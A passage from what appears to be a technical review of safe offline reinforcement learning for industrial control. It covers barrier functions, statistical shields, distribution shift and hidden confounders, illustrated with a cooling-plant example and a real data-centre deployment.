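### Learning a barrier from a log

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train a neural network for $B$ on states that carry a safe or unsafe label. The training loss makes $B$ positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and enforces the barrier condition on the recorded actions. The network could still give high values to states that the data never reach, so they add a conservative term for unseen actions. At each safe state $x$, they sample random actions $v$, predict the next state $x'_v$ with a learned model, and penalise

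$$\tau\ln\sum_{v}\exp\big(B(x'_v)/\tau\big).$$

This term is a smooth version of the largest value among the predicted states. With $\tau=0.1$ and predicted values of 0.5, 0.4 and −1, it equals 0.53, and almost three quarters of its downward push falls on the highest value. The other terms keep the values of recorded states from falling, so training mainly lowers the values of unfamiliar states. The filter then keeps the system away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones.

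A safety filter can also be trained without unsafe examples. Tabbara and Sibai describe an earlier method, in-distribution barrier functions, which uses only safe trajectories. It clones the behaviour policy, treats actions that the clone would rarely take as leading to unsafe states, and trains a barrier function on the resulting data. The method suits people who have only logs, but it blocks harmless untried actions along with dangerous ones.

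Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, replace the labels with a formula $\ell(x)$ that is negative in a failure and measures the distance from failure elsewhere. For a car it could be the distance to an obstacle, and for the cooling plant 32 minus the temperature. The barrier then follows from a recursion:

$$B(x_t)=\min\big\{\ell(x_t),\ \max_{u}B(x_{t+1})\big\}.$$

A state's safety value is the smaller of its own distance from failure and the safety value of the safest state that the next action can reach. Low values therefore pass back to earlier states that cannot avoid them, as in PROCO, but without simulated steps.

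The log does not contain every action, so Tayal and colleagues cannot compute the maximum. They instead use expectile regression, which fits the recorded outcomes but penalises estimates that are too low more than those that are too high. Suppose operators in similar states took two actions equally often, one leading to a value of 1 and the other to −1. Ordinary regression gives 0. Expectile regression with a weight of 0.9 on low estimates and 0.1 on high ones gives 0.8, which is close to the better action's value.

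This is reasonable if the actions caused the difference, but chance can cause it too. If the same action leads to a value of 1 nineteen times in twenty and to −1 once, because the chiller trips, the average is 0.90 and the expectile is 0.99. The trip barely lowers the expectile, even though a safety filter should guard against such rare events. Tayal and colleagues prefer expectiles to a strict maximum because expectiles are less sensitive to chance outcomes, but acknowledge that they did not train the barrier for worst-case disturbances.

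The filters were tested on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. Each filter corrected the same kind of cloned policy.

| Controller | Safety knowledge in training | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | None | 48.9% |
| In-distribution barrier | Safe trajectories | 92.9% |
| Conservative barrier | A safe or unsafe label for each state | 93.6% |
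| V-OCBF | A formula for the distance to the obstacle | 98.3% |
| V-OCBF, with the true equations of motion in the filter | The same formula | 99.5% |
| Barrier trained on a learned model of motion | The same formula | 94.6% |

The unsafe labels made almost no difference here, since the gap between the first two filters' results is within the variation between training runs. The formula helped more. Training the barrier on a learned model made the result almost four percentage points worse (last row), which supports the suspicion about simulated steps. V-OCBF also had the fewest violations on five speed-limit tasks.

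The car's data came from random steering from 1,500 starting points across the area, so they cover the obstacle's surroundings thoroughly, but no plant produces data like that. In a log without failures, $\ell$ is positive at every step, so the recursion makes $B$ positive in every recorded state too. The filter would then have no recorded example of a state in which it should intervene strongly. V-OCBF therefore needs recorded failures or near misses, although nobody has to label them.

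All these filters need a model of how actions change the state during operation, and Tayal and colleagues learn theirs from the same log. When no action satisfies the condition, their filter relaxes it at a penalty and keeps running. They call the safety guarantee idealised and say that nobody has formally verified the learned barrier.

### Shields with a statistical guarantee

A shield restricts which actions a policy may choose in each state, based on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Computing a shield normally requires the true transition probabilities. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from a fixed dataset. They assume a finite number of states and need an expert to specify the unsafe states, the target states that the system should reach, and which transitions are possible.

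For each possible transition, they count how often it followed a state and action that occurred $N$ times, and put a margin on either side of the estimate:

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}} .$$

Here $\delta_T$ is the permitted error probability $\delta$ divided by the number of transitions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the true probabilities lie within their margins. For every action, the shield computes the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. It assumes the least favourable probabilities within the margins and the best choices afterwards. It blocks an action if this chance is below a threshold. An action that never appears in the log has the widest possible margins, so the shield blocks it if it might lead to an unsafe state. For example, running the fans slowly in a warm hall would stay blocked until someone provided data or ruled out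 the danger.

The margins are wide for rare failures. The cooling plant's log shows slow fans in a cool hall 157,680 times, but with 1,000 transitions in the model and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is still 0.0058. If the expert's list does not rule out a direct transition from there to an unsafe state, the shield's worst-case risk is 0.58 per cent a minute, or 75 per cent over a four-hour episode, even though the log contains no such transition. An exact calculation for events that never occurred, similar to the rule of three, would give 0.007 per cent a minute and 1.6 per cent per episode. Galesloot and colleagues note that tighter intervals are possible and chose this formula for its simplicity. With this formula, much of the protection comes from the expert's list of impossible transitions.

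The guarantee also leaves out risks that the policy has already taken. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of causing a failure and otherwise leaves the plant in the same state, from which a risk-free route exists. A shield with a threshold of 99 per cent allows this action every time, but a policy that repeats it for 240 steps fails with a probability of 91 per cent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims a stronger property for a shield also built from sampled transitions, namely that under mild assumptions it permits exactly the policies that are safe in the uncertain model.

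Galesloot and colleagues combine their shield with a method that relies on the log alone. That method improves on the operators' choices only where a state and action occur often enough in the data, and copies them elsewhere. This works well if the operators were safe, which the method has to assume. On four benchmarks, adding the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved average and worst-case performance, especially with little data.

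Engineers would first have to group a plant's measurements into a manageable number of states. Dividing five measurements into ten bands each gives 100,000 states, and ten possible actions for each state make a million state-action pairs. The cooling plant's 525,600 records for the year average about half a record per pair, so most margins would be useless unless the engineers used much coarser bands.

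### Correcting actions in a simulated reactor

In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) test a correction step on a system closer to an industrial plant. The system is a simulated reactor that turns a liquid into a polymer, releasing heat. Above roughly 365 kelvin, the reaction can run away. The controller has to start the reactor up or switch it between two product grades by setting the coolant temperature and the feed of the chemical that starts the reaction.

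The data come from ordinary feedback controllers, with 100 randomly chosen tunings for each scenario. The cost of a step is the distance of the polymer concentration and the temperature from their set-points, so nobody has to label anything. A neural network $\hat c(s,a)$ learns to predict this cost. Its structure makes it convex in the action, which means that for any given state the predicted cost has no local dips in which a search could get stuck. In operation, the correction moves the policy's action downhill:

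$$a\leftarrow a-\eta\,\nabla_a\hat c(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is now the step size. For example, if the predicted cost is $(a-0.6)^2$ and the policy proposes 0.3, a step size of 0.2 moves the action to 0.42.

The convex network's cost predictions had a higher average error than an ordinary network's (2.20 against 0.47), but using it led to lower costs in operation. The two networks often gave opposite directions for adjusting the coolant. Correctly predicting how a change in the action affects cost evidently matters more here than accuracy on recorded actions.

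The table gives average rewards on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded trajectory and 100 is the best. Implicit Q-learning is an offline learner that estimates values only for recorded actions.

| Policy | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

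The correction greatly improved the clone, but implicit Q-learning did much better from the log alone, and correcting it raised its average over the three scenarios only from 92.0 to 92.3. This result gives some support to relying on logs, though the learner had a reward at every step and data from a wide range of controllers, some aggressive enough to risk a runaway. The correction helped more in the worst case, raising the lowest start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1 while slightly lowering the start-up average.

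Durkin and colleagues call the correction a safety layer, but it enforces no limit. It always pushes towards the set-point, even when the action is already safe and a barrier filter would leave it alone. On the upward grade change, the correction made the clone overshoot. The cost also omits the runaway temperature. Durkin and colleagues suggest that other plants could add pressure, flow and temperature limits to the cost, but an engineer would have to supply those limits.

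## Where distribution shift enters and what it breaks

A written temperature limit doesn't depend on the logged data, but nearly everything else a controller learns comes from records of other people's decisions, sometimes made on an older version of the plant. All five approaches therefore depend on how closely the training data resemble the conditions the controller will face. The data and the conditions can differ in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

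| Shift | What differs | Case from the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy shift | The learned policy reaches states or takes actions that the log lacks | To save electricity, the policy runs the fans slowly in a warm hall |
| Labelling shift | The labelled episodes differ from the unlabelled pool | The operator reviews only the episodes in her incident book |
| Plant shift | The plant, its surroundings or its sensors change after the log ends | Dust builds up, the owner replaces a chiller, a summer is unusually hot, or a thermometer drifts |
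| Hidden information | The operators acted on facts that nobody recorded | A phone call warns them that the server load is about to fall |

### When the policy leaves the logged behaviour

A policy can only improve on the logged behaviour by departing from it, which takes it into gaps in the log's coverage. Checking such a policy against a cost limit usually means estimating its cost from the log, and Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call these estimates highly unstable. Their method avoids repeating the estimate at every update by using trial and error during training to choose the penalty weight on cost from a short list. Two candidate weights were enough for good results on the DSRL benchmark.

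Policy shift breaks the semi-coverage condition that pseudo-labels depend on. It also takes a policy beyond the operators' clips, and PreSa's theorem covers only those clips. A certificate remains true of the episodes it certifies, but a cloned policy can drift away from them. A learned safety filter has to predict the consequences of actions that are missing from its training data. Collecting more labels would not fix any of these problems, whatever sampling method the engineers use.

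The usual response to distribution shift is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour was safe. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) prepared data with high rewards, high costs and few safe trajectories for six BulletSafetyGym tasks. BCQ-Lag, a learner that penalises cost and stays close to the behaviour policy, exceeded the cost limit on all six.

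The remedy changes the data before training. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic sequences, starts from a recorded state and generates a short series of states for a requested reward and cost. Another model infers the action that leads from each state to the next, and two more predict each step's reward and cost. BCQ-Lag then trains on the generated data. The table shows averages of the reported figures, with a cost limit of 1. FISOR is a learning method designed to avoid all violations.

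| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.71 | 2.71 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag on the recorded data | 0.78 | 3.21 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.41 | 0.48 | 5 |
| OASIS (BCQ-Lag on generated data) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 6 |

OASIS kept every task within the limit, but it earned nearly a third less reward than BCQ-Lag and took longer to train. Yao and colleagues concede that reaching zero violations is still difficult with poor data. The generator can recombine what a log contains but cannot fill gaps in its coverage. The cost model also learned from a known cost at every step, so the owner of an unlabelled log would first have to estimate those costs.

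Very good operators cause the opposite problem. In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in two simulated buildings, a data centre with two zones and a residential and office building with 13. They took a well-trained controller, added random noise to a share of its actions, and trained a conservative learner on the resulting log. In the office building, the best policies came from logs with noise in 30 to 50 per cent of the actions. In the data centre, the best share was 20 per cent when the noise was weak and 5 per cent, the lowest they tried, when it was strong. Logs close to perfect produced worse policies because they contained too few alternatives.

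The size of the log mattered less. Cutting it from a million transitions to 100,000 made no clear difference, and the cooling plant's log has over 500,000. But the simulated logs contained noise around every state the controller visited, while real operators deviate in some situations and never in others. Wang and colleagues also had a true reward for every step and used the simulator to choose the best version of each policy. Engineers who have only a log lack both the true reward and the simulator, but the result still gives them a reason to keep the less skilled operators' records in the pool, provided that labels identify the unsafe episodes.

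### When the labels come from a different part of the log

Suppose the plant's owner has 10,000 days of records. The first 2,000 predate a retrofit that installed new chillers, and all the labels come from those days because an earlier project had an expert review them. In both periods 10 per cent of the days are unsafe, so comparing incident rates would not reveal the change. The engineers train a filter on the labelled days. It keeps 90 per cent of the safe days in both periods, but it keeps 5 per cent of the unsafe days before the retrofit and 30 per cent afterwards, because the new chillers fail in ways that the old ones did not.

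| | Before the retrofit | After the retrofit | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe days | 1,800 | 7,200 | 9,000 |
| Unsafe days | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Safe days kept | 1,620 | 6,480 | 8,100 |
| Unsafe days kept | 10 | 240 | 250 |
| Unsafe share of the selection | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

The engineers can check only the first column, so they believe 0.6 per cent of their selection is unsafe. The true figure is 3.0 per cent, five times as high.

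A formal test makes this worse by attaching a confidence level to the wrong number. Suppose the engineers want to certify that at most 2.5 per cent of the selection is unsafe, with a 10 per cent chance of error. They draw 200 of the old labels at random, and about 163 of those days are in the selection. The test passes if at most one of the 163 is unsafe, which happens about 74 per cent of the time, and the resulting certificate would be false every time.

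Haroon and Fleming rule this out by requiring a uniform draw from the whole pool. If the expert labels 200 days drawn at random from all 10,000, about 167 of them are in the selection, the same pass mark applies, and the test passes only 4 per cent of the time. This works even if nobody knows that there was a retrofit or which days the filter misjudges.

A random draw does not improve the filter, though, and it describes only the log as a whole. If the proportions were reversed, with 8,000 days before the retrofit and 2,000 after it, 1.2 per cent of all selected days would be unsafe, but the figure for those after the retrofit would be 3.6 per cent. A certificate for the pool could therefore be correct and still understate how often selected days from the present plant are unsafe. Only about 34 of the 200 random labels would fall in the recent part, and on average one of those days would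 be unsafe. Engineers who know the date of the retrofit should draw a separate sample from the days after it.

Reviewing only incidents is a more extreme case of the same shift, because SafeDICE, SafeMIL and OSIL treat any kind of danger missing from the incident book as normal operation. A random sample would show the engineers roughly how common such episodes are, but it may contain too few to train on.

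### When the plant changes after the log ends

A small change in the equipment can make the safety filter in the earlier example fail. The filter assumed that the hall warms by $0.6-u$ degrees a minute at fan speed $u$, and required $u\ge 0.6-0.1B$, where $B$ is the number of degrees below the 32 °C limit. If dust reduces the fans' effect by a quarter, the hall warms by $0.6-0.75u$ degrees a minute, and a policy that always runs the fans as slowly as the filter permits would let the hall settle at 34 °C. If the fans are clean but the thermometer reads one degree too low, the hall settles at 33 °C under the same policy, while the control system displays 32 °C.

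All the learned components can fail when conditions change after the data are logged. Pseudo-labelling assumes that the data come from a single decision process, and that process must stay the same while the policy is in operation. If a chiller is replaced, incidents from the old one may teach the policy to avoid actions that are harmless with the new one, and preferences reflect which actions worked well on the old equipment. Even labelling a random sample of the old log cannot fix this, because the log contains no data from the period when the policy will operate.

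Researchers have seldom tested safe policies under distribution shift. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) calls the combination of robustness and constraints relatively underexplored. Constrained reinforcement learning often assumes that the environment stays fixed, and work on robustness typically leaves out constraints.

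In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight safe-learning algorithms for diabetes care on some simulated patients and tested them on others, across three treatment groups and three age groups. Policies that had met their constraints in training frequently violated safety requirements on the new patients. The patients differed in insulin sensitivity and other traits that the policy could not observe, much as two server halls may differ in hidden air leaks. These policies learned by interacting with a simulator. A fixed log covers fewer alternatives, so a policy trained on one seems unlikely to do better, but the experiment did not test this.

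Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts each patient's blood glucose and discourages doses likely to push it out of range. The prediction model combines learned response patterns, with weights fitted to the patient's recent records. For two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased the time in the healthy range by 13 to 14 per cent. Between 60 and 80 milligrams per decilitre, however, the predictive check is switched off because small errors made it overreact. The original policy then acts alone, even though a reading below 70 already counts as dangerously low. A fixed rule takes over and prescribes sugar only below 60.

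Changes in weather caused less trouble in the building simulations than the shift in the diabetes study. Wang and colleagues trained data-centre controllers on the weather of four American cities and tested them on Hong Kong's. With a record of recent observations as input, the controllers left the permitted temperature band 2.4 per cent of the time, about as often as in the training cities, though they used 5 per cent more power than a rule-based controller. These controllers also learned by interacting with the simulator. They probably coped better than those in the diabetes study because a controller can measure the weather and the building stayed the same.

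The available tests of policies that did learn from fixed data mostly disturb the actions. *EpiFlow* (2026) describes a method that uses a log to learn which states allow a safe continuation. In its tests on three simulated tasks, adding random noise of 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the largest permitted action to the policies' actions raised safety costs only mildly. This is weak evidence of how a policy would perform after a retrofit. Over an hour without correction in the cooling plant, random errors of 0.2 in the fan speed would typically move the temperature by about 1.5 degrees because they partly cancel, whereas a permanent loss of 0.2 would move it by 12 degrees.

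An earlier study, *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024), reports that offline policies for walking robots were more vulnerable to disturbed actions than policies trained by interaction, and that their robustness depended on the coverage of the data. Adding disturbed actions to the training data brought no significant improvement. The study measured reward and included deliberately chosen worst-case disturbances, so it does not contradict the *EpiFlow* result, in which rewards also fell more noticeably than safety.

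### When operators knew something the log does not hold

On hot afternoons the cooling plant's operators sometimes switch off one of two chillers to save electricity, usually after the computing department phones to say that a large job is about to finish. The log contains temperatures, weather and current server load, but not the phone calls. The table shows 1,000 afternoons that look identical in the log.

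| | Load about to fall | Load steady | All afternoons in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller switched off | 270, none overheated | 20, of which 10 overheated | 290, of which 10 overheated (3.4%) |
| Chiller left on | 30, none overheated | 680, of which 34 overheated | 710, of which 34 overheated (4.8%) |

Switching the chiller off overheats the hall half the time when the load is steady, even though it looks slightly safer than leaving it on. A controller that always switched it off would overheat the hall on 35 per cent of afternoons, compared with 3.5 per cent for one that always left it on.

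The phone call is an unmeasured confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data. Write $x$ for the recorded state, $a$ for the action, $y$ for overheating and $u$ for the hidden fact. The log gives the first of these quantities, and the engineers need the second:

$$P(y\mid x,a)=\sum_u P(y\mid x,a,u)\,P(u\mid x,a),\qquad P(y\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_u P(y\mid x,a,u)\,P(u\mid x).$$

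The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the controller takes the action regardless of $u$. The load was about to fall on 93 per cent of the afternoons with the chiller off, compared with 30 per cent of all afternoons. As *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains, the quantity under $\mathrm{do}(a)$ generally cannot be determined from the recorded variables without further assumptions or information. Ten more years of the same log would only make the estimate of 3.4 per cent more precise.

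The assumption that fails here is what *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the condition of no unobserved confounders. Every approach that learns consequences from the log relies on this assumption, which is so common that many papers never mention it. Pessimism offers no protection when it fails, because 290 records count as good coverage. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) makes this point about conservative Q-learning, a standard cautious learner, and adds that good-quality data do not help when key factors are hidden.

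Even copying the operators is unsafe. A clone that samples actions in the recorded proportions, without knowing about the calls, would switch the chiller off on 29 per cent of afternoons and overheat the hall on 12.6 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for the operators. Removing every unsafe afternoon from the training data changes almost nothing, because the chiller was also off on 29 per cent of the safe ones. Checking a random sample of labels could correctly show that the remaining afternoons were all safe. Better labelling cannot solve the problem, because the labels contain no mistakes.

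The easiest solution is to record the missing fact from now on, perhaps with a button that the operator presses after such a call. For the existing log, engineers can look for a proxy, a recorded signal related to the missing fact. Suppose the queue of waiting computing jobs is short on 80 per cent of afternoons when the load is about to fall and on 20 per cent of the others. If it is short on 38 per cent of a group of afternoons, the load was about to fall on (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 30 per cent of them. The proxy is useless if the two shares are equal, and a weak proxy magnifies errors. With shares of 55 and 45 per cent, the calculation divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

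*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses a more general version of this idea. It shows that ordinary models learned from confounded logs are inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data would not make them correct. Its method recovers the expected reward from observable proxies, but requires an invertibility condition. In the simple example, this condition means that the two shares must differ. An engineer cannot easily verify this condition when the relevant variable is hidden.

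There is still little experimental support. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that policies using a proxy earned about 65 per cent more reward in three invented problems, each with a single decision. The comparison policies did not receive the proxy, so the gain may come simply from having another measurement.

Recent history can sometimes serve as a proxy for missing information. When Wang and colleagues gave their controllers the last 20 observations in the office building, the share of time outside the temperature band fell from 46 to 28 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the rule-based controller. Past readings can reveal a slow valve or a rising load, but they are unlikely to reveal what someone learned from a phone call about the next hour.

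The action itself may also be hidden. If an operator turns a valve by hand, the log may contain only the control system's command. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, treat the recorded action as a noisy version of the true one and use the next state as a further clue to what was done. Their method estimates how well a given policy would perform and does not train a new one. They tested it in simulations and on hospital records of sepsis treatment.

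### What the remedies cost

Staying close to the data is the easiest remedy to apply, since it needs no new records or labels. It is popular because of how researchers set up the problem. According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), offline learning treats the policy as a final decision rule, with no chance to correct mistakes later, which leads to caution. However, the policy inherits the operators' bad habits, as any clone does. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) warns that it may also reinforce actions that work only in the absence of disturbances. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) notes that the usual cautious methods lack formal long-term safety guarantees under severe shifts. Staying close to the old behaviour also does not help once the plant itself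 has changed.

Weighting can correct a labelling shift if the engineers know how they chose the episodes. Suppose an alarm went off in 100 of the year's 2,190 episodes. The operator reviews all 100 and finds 30 unsafe, then reviews 100 random episodes from the other 2,090 and finds one unsafe. The unweighted estimate of the unsafe rate is 15.5 per cent. Each random episode represents 20.9 episodes, so the weighted estimate is (30 + 20.9) / 2,190 = 2.3 per cent, close to the true 2 per cent. The weighted estimate has a larger random error because a single random episode can change it so much. If the operator had found no unsafe episodes in the random sample, the estimate would have been 1.4 per cent, and if she had found two, it would have been 3.3 per cent. If she had reviewed only the alarm episodes, no weighting could have estimated how many of the other 2,090 were unsafe.

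The same limit applies to weighting the training data. Yao and colleagues tried giving more weight to safe, high-reward records before they turned to generated data. This worked when the data covered the whole range of behaviour and failed when safe records were scarce.

Another option is to detect unfamiliar states and avoid them or hand control back to a person. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a safety filter that measures the uncertainty of its learned model and steers away from regions where that uncertainty is high. This protects against policy shift and some changes in the plant. The main drawback is false alarms. If the detector flags 1 per cent of ordinary minutes, the cooling plant's operators get about 14 alarms a day, and each one needs a safe fallback, such as the old controller.

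A detector that looks only at states can miss a retrofit, since the temperatures may all be familiar while the fans have a different effect. Comparing predicted with actual temperatures works better. If single predictions have random, independent errors of 0.1 degrees and a fault adds a constant 0.05, the average error over 100 minutes shows the fault clearly. This comparison could still miss a drifting thermometer, whose readings change slowly and consistently, so the engineers would need a second thermometer. Neither the state detector nor the temperature comparison reveals hidden operator information, as in the chiller example, where every state and action is familiar.

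Once the engineers know the plant has changed, they can ask for new labels, which may take the operator another 17 hours after each major change. New labels restore the link between records and safety, but the old transitions still describe the equipment as it was before the change. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) points out that methods for reusing logged data typically assume that the dynamics have not changed.

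*Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts methods for adapting old records into those that change the reward of old transitions according to how poorly they match the new plant, those that discard poorly matching transitions, and those that generate new transitions from a model of the changed plant. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) instead edits the old records. Suppose the cooling plant gets new fans that cool 25 per cent more at every speed. An old record with the fans at 0.5 shows the hall warming by 0.1 degrees a minute. The new fans produce the same change at 0.4, so the method would replace the 0.5 with 0.4 and adjust the reward. It then uses a second model to select the records that fit the new plant.

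Both models, however, have to learn from data recorded after the change, which are scarce at first. The models' errors are likely to be largest for rare events, which matter most for safety. Adapting old data is also not always worthwhile. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) shows that the usefulness of old data depends on both the size of the change and the coverage of the old log. It also notes that, when the change was large, one earlier algorithm could do worse than an algorithm that ignored the old data.

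Questions that can't be answered from the log require new data. A randomised experiment is the cleanest source, because chance, not a phone call, determines the action. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) contrasts randomised experiments with passively recorded data in this way. But an experiment can be harmful, since leaving the chiller off on twenty randomly chosen afternoons would overheat the hall about seven times.

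Smaller changes are less risky. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, Siemens, 2024) proposes repeated rounds of offline learning. In each round, the method fits a model to all the data so far, uses it to train ten policies, runs each policy for 200 steps, and adds the new records to the log. The training loss rewards the policies for behaving differently from one another, so that a round covers more situations. One policy is trained without this reward and serves as the current best.

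They use two kinds of safety limit. One keeps selected measurements within bounds that an expert provides, which works only if the actions change those measurements in a known, linear way. The other penalises actions that would have been unlikely under the earlier policies.

Their tests used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator that *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (2017) introduced to reproduce common difficulties in industrial control. With fixed bounds, the operating cost (a negative reward, not a measure of harm) fell from 216.5 in the initial data to 204.3 after one round and 182.7 after four. Without the push for variety it reached 188.9, with a standard error of 4.8, so the advantage of variety is uncertain. With the other limit, and initial data from a controller meant to resemble a cautious technician, the cost fell from 234.0 to 198.7 in the first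 round and only to 194.0 after two more.

One such round would run partly untested policies on the cooling plant for 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. Najib and colleagues observe that the penalty on unlikely actions also weakens as the data become more varied. If the fans run a little slower in each round and nothing goes wrong, the next round may go further, and the permitted range can grow until it includes a dangerous action. Fixed bounds set by an expert would prevent this, so taking small steps still depends on someone knowing which actions are dangerous.

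## What controllers trained on real plant logs have achieved

Some teams have used policies trained on operational records in working plants, either to control the equipment or to advise its operators. The case closest to the cooling plant is a commercial data centre in China. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports more than 2,000 hours of control there during 2024, with 14 to 21 per cent less energy used for cooling and no temperature violations.

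### A production data centre

The policy controlled two server rooms that host a large video-sharing site. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which blow air over coils of cold water. Every five minutes the policy sets the fan speed and water valve of each unit, up to 22 values in total. It learned from 20 months of logs for Room A (about 180,000 records) and 15 months for Room B (about 140,000). The logs came from the existing PID controllers, the usual choice in industry, which respond to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Each one controls a single unit, so the data cover a narrow range of behaviour.

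Nobody labelled any of the records. The researchers computed the reward from the sensors and control settings:

$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n\ln\big(1+e^{T_n-25}\big)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m\ln\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho}\big).$$

Here $f_m$ and $o_m$ are the fan speed and valve opening of unit $m$, $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in the aisles where the servers draw in air, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$, with a limit $\rho$ that the site's engineers helped to choose. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so running a fan 20 per cent slower saves almost half its electricity. The aisle limit is 25 °C, but the penalty starts below it: each sensor adds 0.05 to the second sum at 22 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 3.05 at 28 °C. The method does not measure violations separately or cap them, so a large enough saving could outweigh a violation.

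To get more out of narrow data, the researchers built knowledge of the room into the model. A graph neural network links each sensor to its neighbours and to the cooling units that affect it, and turns the state and action into vectors $z_s$ and $z_a$. One network, $f$, predicts the change to the next state. Another, $g$, starts from the next state and predicts the change back. Training penalises any disagreement between them:

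$$\ell(z_s,z_a)=\big\|f(z_s,z_a)+g\big(z_s+f(z_s,z_a),\,z_a\big)\big\|^2 .$$

In a simplified version with one temperature, suppose $f$ predicts that the room will warm by 0.3 degrees. If $g$ predicts a change of −0.3 for the reverse step, the loss is zero, and if it predicts −0.1, the loss is 0.04. The idea comes from time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics also hold with time running backwards. The loss only requires the two networks' predictions for the same step to be consistent, so it doesn't depend on heat in a server room flowing backwards, which it does not do.

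The policy then maximises

$$\lambda\,Q(z_s,z_{\pi(s)})-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2-\ell(z_s,z_{\pi(s)}),$$

where $Q$ is the learned value and $a$ the recorded action. The second term keeps the policy near the log. The third discourages actions on which the two networks disagree, which may be a sign that the model has not learned their effects. On a small test system, the policy saved more energy with this consistency term than without it.

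The system averages the policy's last five outputs before sending them to the cooling units. This prevents abrupt changes, but a new decision takes 20 minutes to take full effect at the fans. After a chiller trip in the invented cooling plant, the hall would reach its temperature limit in less than seven minutes.

The table gives the electricity used by the cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by the servers.

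| Controller and dates | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, 5 and 6 May | 4.42 and 4.32 | 6.03 and 6.04 |
| Policy on four units, 7 to 9 May | 3.62 to 3.68 | 5.16 to 5.19 |
| Policy on six units, 23 to 29 September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| Policy on all units, one to two days in October and November | 3.40 | 4.85 |

The largest savings, 21 and 20 per cent, come from comparing the short runs on all units with seven and a half hours of PID control in May. In a better comparison, the policy ran four units in Room B for 14 days, and PID then ran the same four for another 14. The policy used less energy than PID at every server load.

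The percentages also cover only the units inside the rooms, not the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water. The best result in Room A saves about 5 kilowatts, compared with the 578 kilowatts its servers draw. The policy tends to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could shift work to the chillers. The researchers looked at two handovers from PID to the policy and found that the water temperature and pump speed stayed about the same, but they did not measure the chillers' electricity use.

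PID also kept the aisles below 25 °C during the four-week comparison, so the absence of violations does not show that the policy is safer. The absence is also only limited evidence that violations are rare. By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a violation are compatible with up to 13 violations a year, even if every hour counted as an independent test. The runs in the table where the policy controlled all units total only about 79 hours, which would be compatible with up to about 330 violations a year.

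The small test system, with 22 servers and one cooling unit, allowed riskier comparisons. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Conservative Q-learning, an offline learner, used little energy but broke the temperature limit, while the new policy stayed within it. The good safety record in the data centre should therefore be credited to this particular method rather than to offline learning in general. The researchers conclude that simulated benchmarks are often misleading about what works on real equipment.

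### Advice for power-station operators

Xianyuan Zhan, who led the data-centre project, had earlier worked on coal-fired power stations. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends settings for burning coal more efficiently. The team installed it in four Chinese power stations and believes it was the first real-world use of offline reinforcement learning for a critical control task.

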